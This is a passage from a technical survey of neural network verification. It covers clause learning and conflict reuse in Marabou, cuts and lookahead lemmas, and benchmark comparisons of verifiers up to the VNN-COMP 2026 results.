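The left-hand side is at least −0.25 + 0 − 0 + 1 = 0.75, so it can't be 0. This calculation uses the lower bound on x5, which comes from the property, and x3 ≥ 0, which holds whether or not x3 is active. It also uses x4 ≤ 0, which holds only because x4 is inactive. The conflict therefore contains x4 alone, and the learned clause is "x4 is active". Planet finds the same clause through elastic filtering.

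Some of the bounds in a proof come from earlier inferences. For example, if the output of a ReLU is at most 5, its input is at most 5. Marabou stores a proof for each such inference, and the algorithm traces these proofs back until it has collected all the neuron states involved. The resulting conflict is not always the shortest, because a contradiction can have several proofs and the solver supplies only one.

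In this version of Marabou, the SAT solver CaDiCaL makes the decisions and handles backtracking and restarts, while the rest of Marabou acts as the theory solver. Isac and colleagues therefore present it as a DPLL(T) design with clause learning, which is closely related to NeuralSAT's design. They compared three ways of deriving clauses on 2,340 queries about a robot's navigation network, and every version solved all the queries.

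| Version of Marabou | Average time, true properties | Average time, false properties |
|---|---|---|
| No clause learning | 8.29 s | 0.054 s |
| Conflict lists the whole assignment | 3.18 s | 0.094 s |
| Conflict from Gurobi | 3.09 s | 0.091 s |
| Conflict from the proof | 2.34 s | 0.066 s |

This experiment compares long and short clauses, which the experiments with NeuralSAT did not. Most of the improvement on true properties already appears with conflicts that list the whole assignment. However, all three learning versions also used restarts and a new rule for choosing neurons, so this improvement doesn't isolate the effect of the clauses. Deriving the conflicts from proofs reduced the time by another 26%. The version that used Gurobi to find conflicts from which no constraint can be removed was hardly faster than the one with the longest conflicts. Computing such conflicts takes extra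 work, although part of the difference may come from using Gurobi instead of Marabou's own linear-programming engine.

A second experiment, on the 180 ACAS Xu queries with a 30-hour limit per query, comes closer to isolating the effect of learning. Marabou without learning solved 175 queries, and every version with learning solved all 180. On the queries that every version solved, proof-based clauses without restarts reduced the average time from 6,551 to 2,550 seconds, and adding restarts reduced it to 2,308 seconds.

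Isac and colleagues also tried VSIDS, a SAT-solving rule that favours recent conflicts, like the one NeuralSAT's developers are exploring. It reduced the average time by only 1% alone and by about 5% with restarts. They also tried to shorten the conflicts further by leaving out groups of neuron states and checking whether the stored weights still gave a contradiction. This check requires no new linear program, but adding it increased the average time to 2,769 seconds.

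The baseline in both experiments was weak. Marabou could not yet produce proofs for its layer-by-layer bound propagation or its parallel mode, so Isac and colleagues switched off both. Even the best average on ACAS Xu, about 37 minutes, is slow for queries that other verifiers mostly solve in less than 15 minutes.

Better bounds helped far more than learned clauses in a third experiment, which included Marabou with all its optimisations. The experiment used neural activation patterns, which are properties that require certain neurons of a digit classifier to be active or inactive. On 1,020 true properties, the fully optimised Marabou took an average of 10 seconds, and the version with clause learning took 430. NeuralSAT solved 1,018 of them in an average of 766 seconds.

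The order changed when the same 1,020 queries allowed wider input ranges. The learning version solved 612, Marabou 408 and NeuralSAT 156, and all the solved queries had counterexamples. Each query required one pattern and excluded two others, and the learning version could pass these conditions directly to its SAT solver as clauses. NeuralSAT's answers all came from its initial attack rather than its search. All the tools ran on a single CPU, so these results are weak evidence of how NeuralSAT would perform on a GPU.

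### Reusing conflicts in a related query

Many applications involve a series of similar queries about one network. For example, finding the largest radius at which a network is robust around an image requires testing several radii. Verifiers normally start each query from scratch. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) instead keep the conflicts from earlier queries and reuse them in later ones where this is safe.

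A conflict from an old query stays valid for a new one if the new query refines the old one, which requires three things:

- Both queries concern the same network.
- The new input region lies inside the old one.
- The new set of forbidden outputs lies inside the old one.

Suppose a verifier tests robustness at radius ε and learns a conflict, meaning that no counterexample has neuron a active and neuron b inactive. The conflict still holds at radius ε/2. Every image within ε/2 of the original is also within ε, so any counterexample at the smaller radius is also a counterexample at the larger one, with the same neuron states.

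The argument doesn't work from ε/2 to ε, because the larger box contains images that the first query didn't cover. In the running example, no input with x1 between −1 and 1 makes x3 inactive and x4 active. If x1 can go up to 2, the input (2, −0.1) gives x3 = 0, x4 = 0.9 and x5 = −0.1. This is a counterexample to x5 ≤ −0.25, and it has the combination of states that the old conflict excludes. A verifier that kept the conflict would miss it, and if all the counterexamples had these states, it would report a false property as proved.

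The third condition works the same way for the property. Conflicts from a proof of x5 ≤ −0.25 remain valid for x5 ≤ 0, because fewer outputs count as violations. These conflicts may be wrong for a stricter property.

Elsaleh and colleagues search for the largest robust radius by repeatedly narrowing an interval, so the radius can rise or fall from one query to the next. Each query inherits conflicts only from queries with a larger radius. After a proof at radius ε, all later radii are larger, so no later query uses the conflicts from that proof. The useful conflicts come from queries that ended with a counterexample or timed out.

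The implementation adds CaDiCaL to Marabou. After computing bounds for a subproblem, Marabou passes the known neuron states to CaDiCaL, which checks them against the stored conflicts. CaDiCaL can close the subproblem or infer the states of more neurons.

| Task | Time without reuse | Time with reuse | Queries or images solved | Stored conflicts | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust radius, 1,000 digit images | 315.6 s | 233.5 s | 160 → 185 | 107.4 | 8.2 |
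| Spacecraft docking, 491 queries | 84.1 s | 43.9 s | 489 → 491 | 7.9 | 1.7 |

All columns except the number solved are averages. "Effects" counts how often a stored conflict closed a subproblem or fixed a neuron. The digit network has two layers of 256 neurons and comes from VNN-COMP. The docking queries check a neural Lyapunov function for a controller with a four-dimensional state. If Marabou can't settle one of them within five seconds, it halves the input region and starts a new query on each half, with a longer time limit. Both new queries refine the original and inherit its conflicts, but they can't use each other's.

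Reusing stored conflicts nearly halved the average time for the docking queries, even though the conflicts rarely had an effect. A few inferences may have been enough because one near the top of the search tree can remove a large part of it. Elsaleh and colleagues don't shorten their conflicts, so many may contain unnecessary neuron states that make them apply less often.

Reusing conflicts helped much less in the third task, which looks for a small set of pixels that is enough to determine how a network classifies a traffic sign. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced conflicts that a later query could reuse. For those images, reuse reduced the average size of the final set from 848.5 to 844.2 pixels, although the set shrank faster with reuse after about 20 seconds.

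### From clauses to cuts

In branch and bound, the counterpart of a learned clause is a cutting plane, or cut. A cut is an extra linear inequality that removes part of the relaxation without removing any possible counterexample. GCP-CROWN (2022) extends the bound propagation of α,β-CROWN to general cuts. BICCOS (2024) infers cuts from branches the verifier has already closed.

These cuts use the 0-or-1 variables of the mixed-integer encoding. Let z_a be 1 if neuron a is active and 0 if it is inactive, and define z_b in the same way for neuron b. (These variables are not ReLU inputs like z3 and z4 in the running example.) Suppose the verifier has learned that "a active and b inactive" is impossible. The sum z_a + (1 − z_b) counts how many of these two states hold, and it equals 2 only for the forbidden combination. The conflict therefore becomes

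z_a + (1 − z_b) ≤ 1, or more simply z_a ≤ z_b.

*Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (Davis and Wu, 2026) gives the general form of the cut that BICCOS uses. For a conflict with a set A of active neurons and a set I of inactive ones, the sum of the variables for the neurons in A minus the sum for those in I is at most the number of neurons in A minus one. When A contains only a and I contains only b, this is again z_a − z_b ≤ 0.

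If every variable is 0 or 1, the cut and the clause exclude the same combinations. They differ before the verifier has split on the neurons, when the relaxation allows fractional values. The clause "a is inactive or b is active" has no effect until the state of one of the two neurons is known. The cut already restricts the fractional values, so if the relaxation sets z_a to 0.7, z_b must be at least 0.7.

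A learned cut can lower a bound without any split. Suppose the outputs of two neurons, x_a and x_b, have upper bounds of 1, and the relaxation lets both reach 1 at the same input, so that x_a + x_b can be 2. The verifier then closes a branch and learns that a and b can't both be active, which gives the cut z_a + z_b ≤ 1. The mixed-integer encoding already contains x_a ≤ z_a and x_b ≤ z_b, so x_a + x_b is now at most 1. If the verifier stored the same conflict only as a clause, the bound would stay at 2 until a split fixed the state of a or b.

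A cut doesn't always improve the bound being verified. In the running example, x4 can't be active while x3 is inactive, so a cut can exclude that combination. At the input (1, −2), the triangle relaxation allows x4 = 2/3, and the cut lowers this to 0. But x5 reaches its maximum over the relaxation, which is 0, at (1, −1), where the cut excludes nothing, so the bound on x5 stays the same.

Bound propagation can handle a cut much as β-CROWN handles a split. For a cut z_a ≤ z_b, the verifier adds μ(z_b − z_a), with μ ≥ 0, to an upper bound and optimises μ together with the slopes α and the multipliers β.

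Long conflicts produce weak cuts. A conflict with 16 active neurons only requires the sum of their variables to be at most 15. The relaxation can satisfy this with every variable at 15/16, so the cut restricts it very little. Shortening a conflict therefore strengthens the cut and makes it apply in more subproblems.

### Lookahead lemmas

The methods described so far learn only from branches that the search has already closed. Davis and Wu also look for facts, which they call lemmas, before the search begins. They fix each unstable neuron first as active and then as inactive, and calculate bounds for each case. If one case is impossible, the neuron must be in the other state. If a case is possible but forces another neuron into one state, they record the implication.

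In the running example, fixing x4 as either inactive or active gives an upper bound on x5 that contradicts the negated property. The two resulting lemmas contradict each other, which proves the property before the search starts.

Checking both states of every neuron with the full bounding method would take too long, so Marabou uses a single pass of bound propagation and a simplex check of at most 400 pivots, while α,β-CROWN uses one pass of α-CROWN without optimising the slopes again. Each state also gives new bounds for the other neurons. Since one of the two states must hold, the weaker of the two bounds is valid without a split, and it can be tighter than the original bound. When the search later fixes a neuron's state for the whole problem, the verifier can repeat the procedure and may find more lemmas.

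The implications also help shorten learned conflicts. Suppose the verifier has learned that neurons 3, 8 and 12 can't all be active, and a lemma shows that neuron 3 is active whenever neuron 8 is. The verifier can then drop neuron 3 from the conflict. It can also rebuild a conflict one neuron state at a time, computing bounds after each step, and stop as soon as the states contradict each other.

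Davis and Wu added this procedure to recent versions of Marabou and α,β-CROWN. The Marabou version already learned clauses from proofs, using a later version of the method by Isac and colleagues, and the α,β-CROWN version already used BICCOS cuts. Because both already learned from closed branches, any gain is beyond what that learning provides. The table shows the results for true properties before and after the procedure was added.

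| Verifier and test networks | Properties proved | Average subproblems | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou, ACAS Xu | 99 → 124 | 1,724 → 795 | 142 → 76 s |
| Marabou, digit classifiers | 102 → 137 | 16 → 13 | 13 → 38 s |
| Marabou, language classifiers | 242 → 266 | 3,983 → 2,309 | 43 → 26 s |
| α,β-CROWN, CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv | 91 → 92 | 2,447 → 1,583 | 5.1 → 4.3 s |
| α,β-CROWN, CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix | 88 → 90 | 4,434 → 2,713 | 13.3 → 10.1 s |
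| α,β-CROWN, CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv | 95 → 97 | 9,096 → 2,652 | 17.9 → 16.1 s |
| α,β-CROWN, TinyImageNet | 131 → 135 | 1,684 → 1,763 | 31.0 → 30.0 s |

Marabou's average time on the digit classifiers rose partly because it now also solved harder problems that had timed out. On the language classifiers, it found 21 fewer counterexamples. Davis and Wu attribute this to the changed search order, which can delay the subproblem that contains a counterexample.

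The experiments don't test the parts of the method separately, but shorter conflicts can't explain the whole gain, because Marabou proved 35 more properties on the digit classifiers and the shortening step ran on only 16 queries. The tighter bounds from the initial checks affected far more queries. On ACAS Xu, checking a neuron tightened about four bounds on average.

The shortening step succeeded in at least 93% of attempts in Marabou, so even conflicts derived from proofs often contained unnecessary neuron states. In α,β-CROWN, it succeeded in 16% to 47% of attempts.

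### Learning on a GPU

Clause learning suits a sequential search, in which the solver can use each new conflict before it examines the next subproblem. β-CROWN, however, may bound 4,096 subproblems at once. If one yields a short conflict that rules out a hundred others in the same batch, the GPU has already bounded those hundred. Liu and colleagues make a similar complaint about conventional multithreaded SAT solving. VeriStable's clauses also help only from the next batch onwards.

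Skipping a subproblem also saves a verifier less time when it runs on a GPU. On ACAS Xu, lookahead lemmas reduced Marabou's average number of subproblems by 54% and its average time by 47%. On CNN-B-Adv, they reduced α,β-CROWN's subproblems by 71% but its time by only 10%. These percentages are approximate because the averages with and without the lemmas cover slightly different sets of solved properties. One would still expect this contrast if the GPU takes almost as long to process a partly filled batch as a full one.

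Some kinds of learning fit this hardware better. A cut enters the bound calculation as an extra term, so the verifier can apply it to a whole batch in the same matrix operations. The initial lookahead checks are independent, so they can run in parallel. They took between 0.2% and 6% of α,β-CROWN's running time, compared with 19% of Marabou's on the digit classifiers.

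## Side-by-side experiments on small and wide networks

In *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Rudy Bunel and colleagues ran one of the earliest tests of several complete verifiers on the same problems. They compared Reluplex and Planet with a mixed-integer solver and their own new verifiers. They also argued that Reluplex and Planet, which their developers had presented as satisfiability solvers, are special cases of branch and bound.

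### Reluplex and Planet as branch and bound

To treat all the methods alike, Bunel and colleagues rewrite every verification problem as a minimisation problem. They add layers to the end of the network that compute a single number, which is positive if the property holds for the given input and negative if it fails. For the property x5 ≤ −0.25 in the running example, this number is −0.25 − x5. If a property combines two conditions with the numbers y1 and y2, the layers compute max(y1, y2) when at least one condition must hold and −max(−y1, −y2) when both must hold. If the minimum over the input region is negative, the input that attains it is a counterexample. A positive minimum proves the property and equals the margin by which it holds, which is 0.25 in the example.

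A branch-and-bound verifier for this problem needs a way to pick the next open subproblem, a rule for splitting it, and methods for bounding the minimum from below and above. Reluplex and Planet both split on neurons, and neither ranks its open subproblems. They differ mainly in the lower bound. Planet uses the triangle relaxation, while Reluplex keeps the triangle's two lower edges but replaces the slanted upper edge with x ≤ u. In the running example, Reluplex's relaxation allows x4 = 2 at the input (1, −1), where x3 can be 0, so x5 can be as high as 1. This bound is no better than the one from interval arithmetic, while the triangle relaxation gives 0.

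The network's output at any real input is an upper bound on the minimum. Reluplex's repairs amount to a search for an input with a negative output. According to Bunel and colleagues, Planet has no such search and returns a counterexample only once it has assigned every neuron a state.

This description covers the search tree but has no place for learned clauses.

The comparison suggested several improvements. Planet builds its linear relaxation once, but a verifier can rebuild it for every subproblem, using the tighter bounds that follow from the split. A verifier can also split the input region instead of the neurons. Bunel and colleagues' best verifier, BaBSB, tries cutting each input's range in half and quickly estimates a bound for each half. It then makes the cut whose weaker half has the best bound.

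In the running example, that cut is at x2 = 0. Where x2 is at most 0, z4 is at most 0, so x4 is inactive and x5 is at most −1. Where x2 is at least 0, z3 is at least 0.5, so x3 is active. The triangle for x4 then gives x5 ≤ x1 − 1.5, which is at most −0.5. This single cut therefore proves x5 ≤ −0.25. A cut at x1 = 0 narrowly fails, because the bound on x5 is −0.2 in the half where x1 is positive.

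### Tight bounds against fast steps

Bunel and colleagues tested the methods on the 500 vehicle-collision problems from the Planet experiments and on 188 ACAS Xu problems. They allowed each method one processor core and up to two hours per problem. Most methods solved all the collision problems in about 10 seconds, so only the ACAS Xu problems showed clear differences between the methods.

On ACAS Xu, Reluplex solved 79.26% of the problems in two hours, more than Planet or the mixed-integer solver did. BaBSB solved 98.40% in one hour and reached Reluplex's success rate in about a hundredth of the time. Planet found none of the counterexamples.

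| Method | How it splits | Average time per subproblem |
|---|---|---|
| BaBSB | inputs, after estimating each cut | 1.81 s |
| BaB | inputs, always the longest range | 2.11 s |
| reluBaB | neurons, in layer order | 1.69 s |
| Reluplex | neurons it has repaired often | 0.30 s |
| Mixed-integer solver (Gurobi) | 0-or-1 variables | 0.017 s |
| Planet | neurons | 0.0015 s |

BaBSB took about 1,200 times as long per subproblem as Planet but needed far fewer subproblems. Part of the gain came from rebuilding the relaxation, since reluBaB did much better than Planet with the same kind of split and the same triangle relaxation. Estimating the effect of possible splits before choosing one reduced the number of subproblems by another factor of ten compared with BaB. Splitting inputs instead of neurons made little difference by itself, as BaB and reluBaB performed similarly.

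*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, the expanded version of the study, warns that the tools differ in their linear programming solvers as well as their search. Reluplex and Planet used GLPK, while the other methods used Gurobi, which may be faster. A faster solver probably wouldn't close a hundredfold gap, but the experiment doesn't show how much it would narrow it.

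### NeuralSAT and five other verifiers

Later verifiers avoid the choice between tight bounds and fast steps by computing good bounds for many subproblems at once on a GPU. Duong and colleagues compared NeuralSAT with two other verifiers of this kind, α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB, and with two that run on CPUs, nnenum and Marabou (both the VNN-COMP 2021 and 2022 versions). The study appeared in 2024, but the other verifiers date from 2021 and 2022, so the results don't rank the current tools.

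| Problem set | Networks | Inputs | ReLUs per network | Problems | No tool solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 45 | 5 | 300 | 186 | 0 |
| MNISTFC (digits) | 3 | 784 | 500–1,500 | 90 | 11 |
| CIFAR2020 | 3 | 3,072 | 17,000–62,000 | 203 | 11 |
| RESNET_A/B | 2 | 3,072 | 11,000 | 144 | 72 |
| CIFAR_GDVB | 42 | 3,072 | 9,000–49,000 | 60 | 0 |

All the tools ran on one machine with a 64-core processor, 128 gigabytes of memory and an Nvidia 4090 GPU. The time limit was 1,800 seconds per problem for CIFAR_GDVB and 900 seconds for the other sets. Duong and colleagues ran each problem three times and used the median result. No tool gave a wrong answer.

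Each cell in the next table gives the number of proofs, then the number of counterexamples. A dash means that the tool didn't work on that set.

| Verifier | ACAS Xu | MNISTFC | CIFAR2020 | RESNET_A/B | CIFAR_GDVB | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 139 + 46 | 56 + 22 | 148 + 42 | 49 + 23 | 60 + 0 | 585 |
| NeuralSAT | 137 + 47 | 34 + 23 | 144 + 43 | 38 + 23 | 58 + 0 | 547 |
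| MN-BaB | 105 + 47 | 36 + 10 | 145 + 36 | 34 + 23 | 47 + 0 | 483 |
| nnenum | 139 + 47 | 39 + 13 | 50 + 18 | – | – | 306 |
| Marabou 2021 | 138 + 46 | 35 + 20 | – | – | – | 239 |
| Marabou 2022 | 97 + 45 | 29 + 18 | – | – | – | 189 |

On the three sets of larger networks, α,β-CROWN solved 322 problems, NeuralSAT 306 and MN-BaB 285. Duong and colleagues write that Marabou could not scale to these networks, but they also report that it returned errors, rather than timeouts, on every CIFAR2020 problem. The errors may mean only that Marabou couldn't process the networks, in which case the experiment doesn't show how well its search would have scaled.

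Duong and colleagues also take NeuralSAT's advantage over Marabou on large networks as evidence for clause learning. But NeuralSAT also computes fast linear bounds on a GPU, and α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB solved a similar number of these problems without clause learning. The restart experiment described earlier doesn't isolate the effect of clause learning either, because both versions used it.

### Points and solved problems

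Rankings on the small networks can depend heavily on the scoring. VNN-COMP 2022 gave 10 points for a proof, 10 for a counterexample found by a tool's main search, and 1 for a counterexample found by a separate attack. The tools didn't report how they had found their counterexamples, so Duong and colleagues gave 1 point for every counterexample. They acknowledge that this probably put NeuralSAT at a disadvantage, since it found the most counterexamples.

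| Verifier | ACAS Xu: points | Solved | MNISTFC: points | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,436 | 185 | 582 | 78 |
| nnenum | 1,437 | 186 | 403 | 52 |
| Marabou 2021 | 1,426 | 184 | 370 | 55 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,417 | 184 | 363 | 57 |

Duong and colleagues conclude from the points that nnenum and Marabou outperform NeuralSAT on small networks. By number of solved problems, however, the three tools are almost level on ACAS Xu, and their order on MNISTFC is reversed. NeuralSAT also solved more problems than MN-BaB on CIFAR2020 (187 against 181), although it scored 3 points fewer.

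A counterexample answers a query as completely as a proof does, so a user has good reason to count both equally. But it is weaker evidence about the search, because a quick attack may have found it before the search began. Counting only proofs, nnenum has 39 on MNISTFC, Marabou 2021 has 35, and NeuralSAT has 34. On ACAS Xu, they have 139, 138, and 137, respectively. These differences are too small to support a general ranking on small networks.

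On MNISTFC, α,β-CROWN had a clear lead over all the other verifiers. It proved all 56 of the properties known to be true, 17 more than nnenum. One possible reason is that α,β-CROWN can use a mixed-integer solver on small networks, an option that NeuralSAT gained only later.

### Input dimension

The number of neurons explains only part of these results. Half of the RESNET_A/B problems were not solved by any tool, although those networks have only 11,000 ReLUs. On CIFAR2020, whose networks have up to 62,000 ReLUs, only 5% of the problems remained unsolved, compared with 12% on MNISTFC, whose largest network has 1,500. A network can be large because it has many inputs, wide layers, many layers or many unstable neurons, and each of these makes verification harder in a different way.

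Input splitting is the method most affected by the number of inputs. Cutting every input's range in half once creates 32 boxes for ACAS Xu but 2^3072 for a CIFAR image. A verifier can cut fewer ranges, but each cut for a CIFAR image narrows only one of 3,072 inputs and usually does little to tighten the output bounds. BaBSB also takes longer to estimate the best cut when there are more inputs, because it has to try each one.

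*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, however, describes two advantages of input splitting over neuron splitting when there are few inputs. A smaller input box tightens the bounds in every layer, whereas fixing a neuron's state may not improve the bounds in earlier layers. Splitting the box also never produces an empty subproblem, whereas neuron splitting can produce a combination of states that no input satisfies.

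Having few inputs also limits the number of activation patterns, as described earlier for nnenum. To calculate the limit, let R(n, d) be the largest possible number of patterns for one layer of n ReLUs over d inputs. Each new neuron's boundary adds one region for every piece into which the existing boundaries divide it. The boundary has one dimension fewer than the space, so there are at most R(n − 1, d − 1) such pieces. This gives

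R(n, d) = R(n − 1, d) + R(n − 1, d − 1)

and, since R(0, d) = R(n, 0) = 1, the solution is

R(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n neurons. For 300 ReLUs and five inputs, the sum is 19,918,128,986, or about 2 × 10^10, compared with 2^300 (about 2 × 10^90) without the limit on inputs.

### Depth, width and unstable neurons

An ACAS Xu network has its 300 ReLUs in six layers of 50, so the limit for a single layer doesn't apply directly. The first layer can divide the input space into at most about 2.4 million regions. Within each region, the second layer's inputs are linear functions of the five network inputs, so the second layer can divide that region into at most about 2.4 million parts. Repeating this for all six layers gives a limit of about 2 × 10^38. Spreading the same neurons over more layers therefore greatly raises the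 limit, although it stays far below 2^300. A real network may have far fewer regions, particularly if the property covers only a small part of the input space.

Depth also loosens the bounds, because each layer's relaxation depends on bounds that already contain the approximation errors of earlier layers. Bunel and colleagues found that rebuilding the relaxation for each subproblem helped more on the ACAS Xu networks than on the shallower collision network. On ACAS Xu, the mixed-integer solver was also much slower with interval bounds than with bounds from the triangle relaxation.

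Davis and colleagues found a similar pattern in their experiments with Marabou. They tested each digit classifier on 500 problems with a limit of 30 minutes. With the BaBSR rule and no lookahead, Marabou solved 370 problems for a network with two layers of 256 neurons, 281 with four such layers and 248 with six. The deeper of these networks also have more neurons. But a fourth network, with 20 layers of 20 neurons, has only 400 ReLUs, the fewest of the four, and Marabou solved only 183 of its problems. The networks were trained separately, so their weights may account for some of the difference.

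Bunel and colleagues changed one feature at a time, including width, in a small digit classifier with 10 inputs and four layers of 25 neurons. All the methods took longer with more inputs and with wider layers. Bunel and colleagues attribute the effect of width to the greater number of ReLUs. Problems with a small margin were much harder than problems whose property was clearly true or clearly false. The trends were similar for all the methods, so some problems seem to be hard whichever verifier one uses. But every change in architecture required a newly trained network, and none of the methods solved more than half of the 27 problems.

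A larger network also makes each step slower, even before the verifier splits anything. In the expanded study, a linear program for a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs took more than 2 seconds to solve, compared with 0.17 seconds for a version with 1,226.

The number of unstable neurons depends on the input region as well as the network. If the region is a single image, every ReLU has a known state. As the radius grows, more neurons can change state, and the wider ranges make the relaxations looser. The expanded study therefore varied the radius on a fixed network to obtain easier and harder problems. The number of unstable neurons could explain why a network with 62,000 ReLUs is sometimes easier to verify than one with 11,000, but Duong and colleagues describe their networks only by their numbers of neurons and parameters.

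### Hardware, tuning and the choice of problems

The comparison by Duong and colleagues also partly compares hardware. The three tools that did best on the large networks could use the GPU, while nnenum and Marabou could use only the CPU. The overall result matters to a user with this machine, but it doesn't show that over-approximation is a better method than constraint solving.

Differences between versions of the same verifier can be just as large. The 2021 version of Marabou, a constraint-based verifier, solved 184 ACAS Xu problems, and the 2022 version solved 142. That gap is much larger than the gaps between Marabou 2021, nnenum and NeuralSAT on the same set.

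Tuning gave α,β-CROWN an advantage. NeuralSAT's rivals all ran with the scripts their developers had prepared for the competition, and α,β-CROWN's developers had adjusted an average of ten parameters for each set of problems. Duong and colleagues didn't tune NeuralSAT.

The selection of CIFAR_GDVB, by contrast, favored NeuralSAT. This set, which the restart experiment also used, leaves out problems that α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB solved within 20 seconds, with no such filter for NeuralSAT. It therefore excludes many of the other two verifiers' best results. α,β-CROWN still solved all 60 remaining problems, two more than NeuralSAT, so its lead is stronger evidence than a two-problem margin would otherwise be. MN-BaB solved 47, and the filter may partly explain its lower total.

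Some of these differences remain in more recent work. In 2026, Davis and colleagues tested both Marabou and α,β-CROWN, but on different problems. Marabou had four processor cores and 30 minutes per problem, while α,β-CROWN had an A100 GPU, 96 cores and between 200 and 450 seconds. The experiment shows how lookahead affects each tool and doesn't compare the tools with each other. In 2025, Isac and colleagues gave Marabou and NeuralSAT the same queries, but only on a single CPU.

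### Do the verifiers solve different problems?

*Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) examined whether different verifiers solve the same problems, which total counts don't show. It compared eight verifiers on 79 image classifiers, using 100 images for each network. All the tools ran with their default settings, as a non-expert might run them, and with a limit of one hour per problem. The CPU-based tools each had a single core and 3 GB of memory, and the others had an older GPU, the GTX 1080 Ti.

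A verifier's marginal contribution to a group of verifiers is the number of problems the group can no longer solve without it. This measure can undervalue good tools. If two verifiers solve the same 100 problems, removing either one changes nothing, so both have a marginal contribution of 0.

The Shapley value corrects for this. It adds the verifiers to the group one at a time and averages each verifier's contribution over all possible orders:

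φ(v) = (1/n!) × the sum, over all n! orders, of s(P ∪ {v}) − s(P)

Here P is the set of verifiers that come before v, and s is the number of problems that at least one verifier in a set can solve. The result is the same as splitting one point for each solved problem equally among the verifiers that solve it. The two identical verifiers would get 50 points each.

The table gives results for ReLU networks without max-pooling at a radius of 0.012, on 2,500 digit problems and 2,500 CIFAR-10 problems. The Shapley shares add up to 100% within each hardware group, apart from rounding.

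| Verifier | Hardware | Digits solved | Shapley share | CIFAR-10 solved | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | processor | 1,799 | 32% | 841 | 34% |
| nnenum | processor | 1,754 | 31% | 76 | 3% |
| Marabou | processor | 1,001 | 16% | 400 | 12% |
| Neurify | processor | 871 | 14% | 915 | 42% |
| BaBSB | processor | 358 | 6% | 307 | 9% |
| α,β-CROWN | GPU | 2,247 | 42% | 1,828 | 29% |
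| MN-BaB | GPU | 2,103 | 39% | 1,639 | 26% |
| BaDNB | GPU | 1,188 | 19% | 2,332 | 45% |

VeriNet and Neurify propagate symbolic bounds, and BaDNB is a GPU-based successor to BaBSB. No verifier leads on both sets within its hardware group, and König concludes that the best verifiers strongly complement each other. α,β-CROWN solved the most digit problems, but its marginal contribution was 0 because MN-BaB or BaDNB also solved each one.

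Combining tools brought only a modest practical gain at this radius. The best single verifier in each hardware group solved between 94% and 99% of the problems that its group could solve. VeriNet and nnenum, given half an hour each, together solved 1,817 digit problems, only 18 more than VeriNet alone solved in an hour. On CIFAR-10, splitting the hour between Neurify and VeriNet raised the number of solved problems from 915 to 963.

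Some of the apparent differences in strength also come from software compatibility. Neurify failed on many digit networks because it accepts images only as arrays with two or four dimensions, and these networks used three. The processor-based tools mostly returned errors on the CIFAR-10 networks, and BaDNB couldn't process many of the digit networks. nnenum often ran out of memory, but raising its memory limit to 30 gigabytes mainly turned these failures into timeouts.

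The two sets also test different abilities. Of the 2,308 digit problems that the GPU-based tools solved between them, 2,180 ended in proofs, while 2,262 of the 2,364 CIFAR-10 problems ended in counterexamples. BaDNB's lead on CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence of how well it proves true properties.

Marabou became more useful at larger radii. At a radius of 0.012, it solved 20 digit-classification problems that no other processor-based tool did. Over nine radii from 0.004 to 0.04, it solved 784 such problems, the most of the five tools, and its share of these unique results rose steeply with the radius. A likely explanation is that wider input ranges loosen the linear bounds and leave more neurons unstable, which reduces the advantage of tools that rely mainly on those bounds.

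König also compared the two hardware groups by price. Renting a GPU machine from Amazon cost 46.9 times as much per hour as renting a small CPU machine, so the GPU-based tools got about 77 seconds for every hour the others had. Even with this shorter time limit, α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB were often the most cost-efficient choices. But across all nine radii, Marabou had the largest marginal contribution of the eight verifiers on the digit networks.

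## Results of the yearly competition, VNN-COMP

α,β-CROWN won VNN-COMP 2026, as it had in the two previous years. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, rank 13 tools from 11 teams. The organisers presented the results in Lisbon on 24 July.

| Tool | 2026 | 2025 | 2024 | Main method | Machine in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
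| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 | 1 | linear bounds, splitting | GPU |
| Vibecheck | 2 | – | – | several methods combined | GPU |
| PyRAT | 3 | 3 | 2 | zonotopes, splitting | GPU |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 2 | 8 | DPLL(T) with linear bounds | GPU |
| NNV | 5 | 5 | 5 | star sets | GPU |
| CORA | 6 | 4 | 7 | zonotopes, splitting | GPU |
| Bright | 7 | – | – | linear bounds, splitting | GPU |
| n2v | 8 | – | – | star sets | GPU |
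| SuperSimple | 9 | – | – | linear bounds, no splitting | CPU |
| ACT | 10 | – | – | abstract bounds, splitting | GPU |
| nnenum | 11 | 6 | 4 | star sets | CPU |
| SobolBox | 12 | 7 | – | sampling | CPU |
| Agate | 13 | – | – | intervals, input splitting | GPU |
| Marabou | – | – | 3 | constraint solving | – |

The runner-up, Vibecheck, was new. Stanley Bak's group, which also develops nnenum, wrote it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. Vibecheck combines bound propagation with optimised slopes, zonotopes, star sets, a mixed-integer solver and branch and bound on a GPU. A small team can apparently now build a competitive verifier quickly from known techniques. But because Vibecheck uses so many methods, we can't infer much from its ranking about how well any one of them works.

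NeuralSAT fell from second to fourth place. The 2025 and 2026 reports list the same version of its code, so the tool may not have changed, but the main ranking grew from 16 to 24 benchmarks.

nnenum came eleventh, but it entered only 12 of those 24 benchmarks. SuperSimple finished two places higher without ever splitting a problem. It tries a gradient-based attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and gives up if none of them settles the question. Its developer entered it as a baseline to reveal which benchmarks have become too easy. It took part in all of them, and the scoring rewards that.

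### How the scoring works

A benchmark is a set of related problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The people who propose a benchmark choose its time limits, which should total no more than six hours. Benchmarks that get votes from at least half of the participants form the regular track, and the others go into a separately scored extended track.

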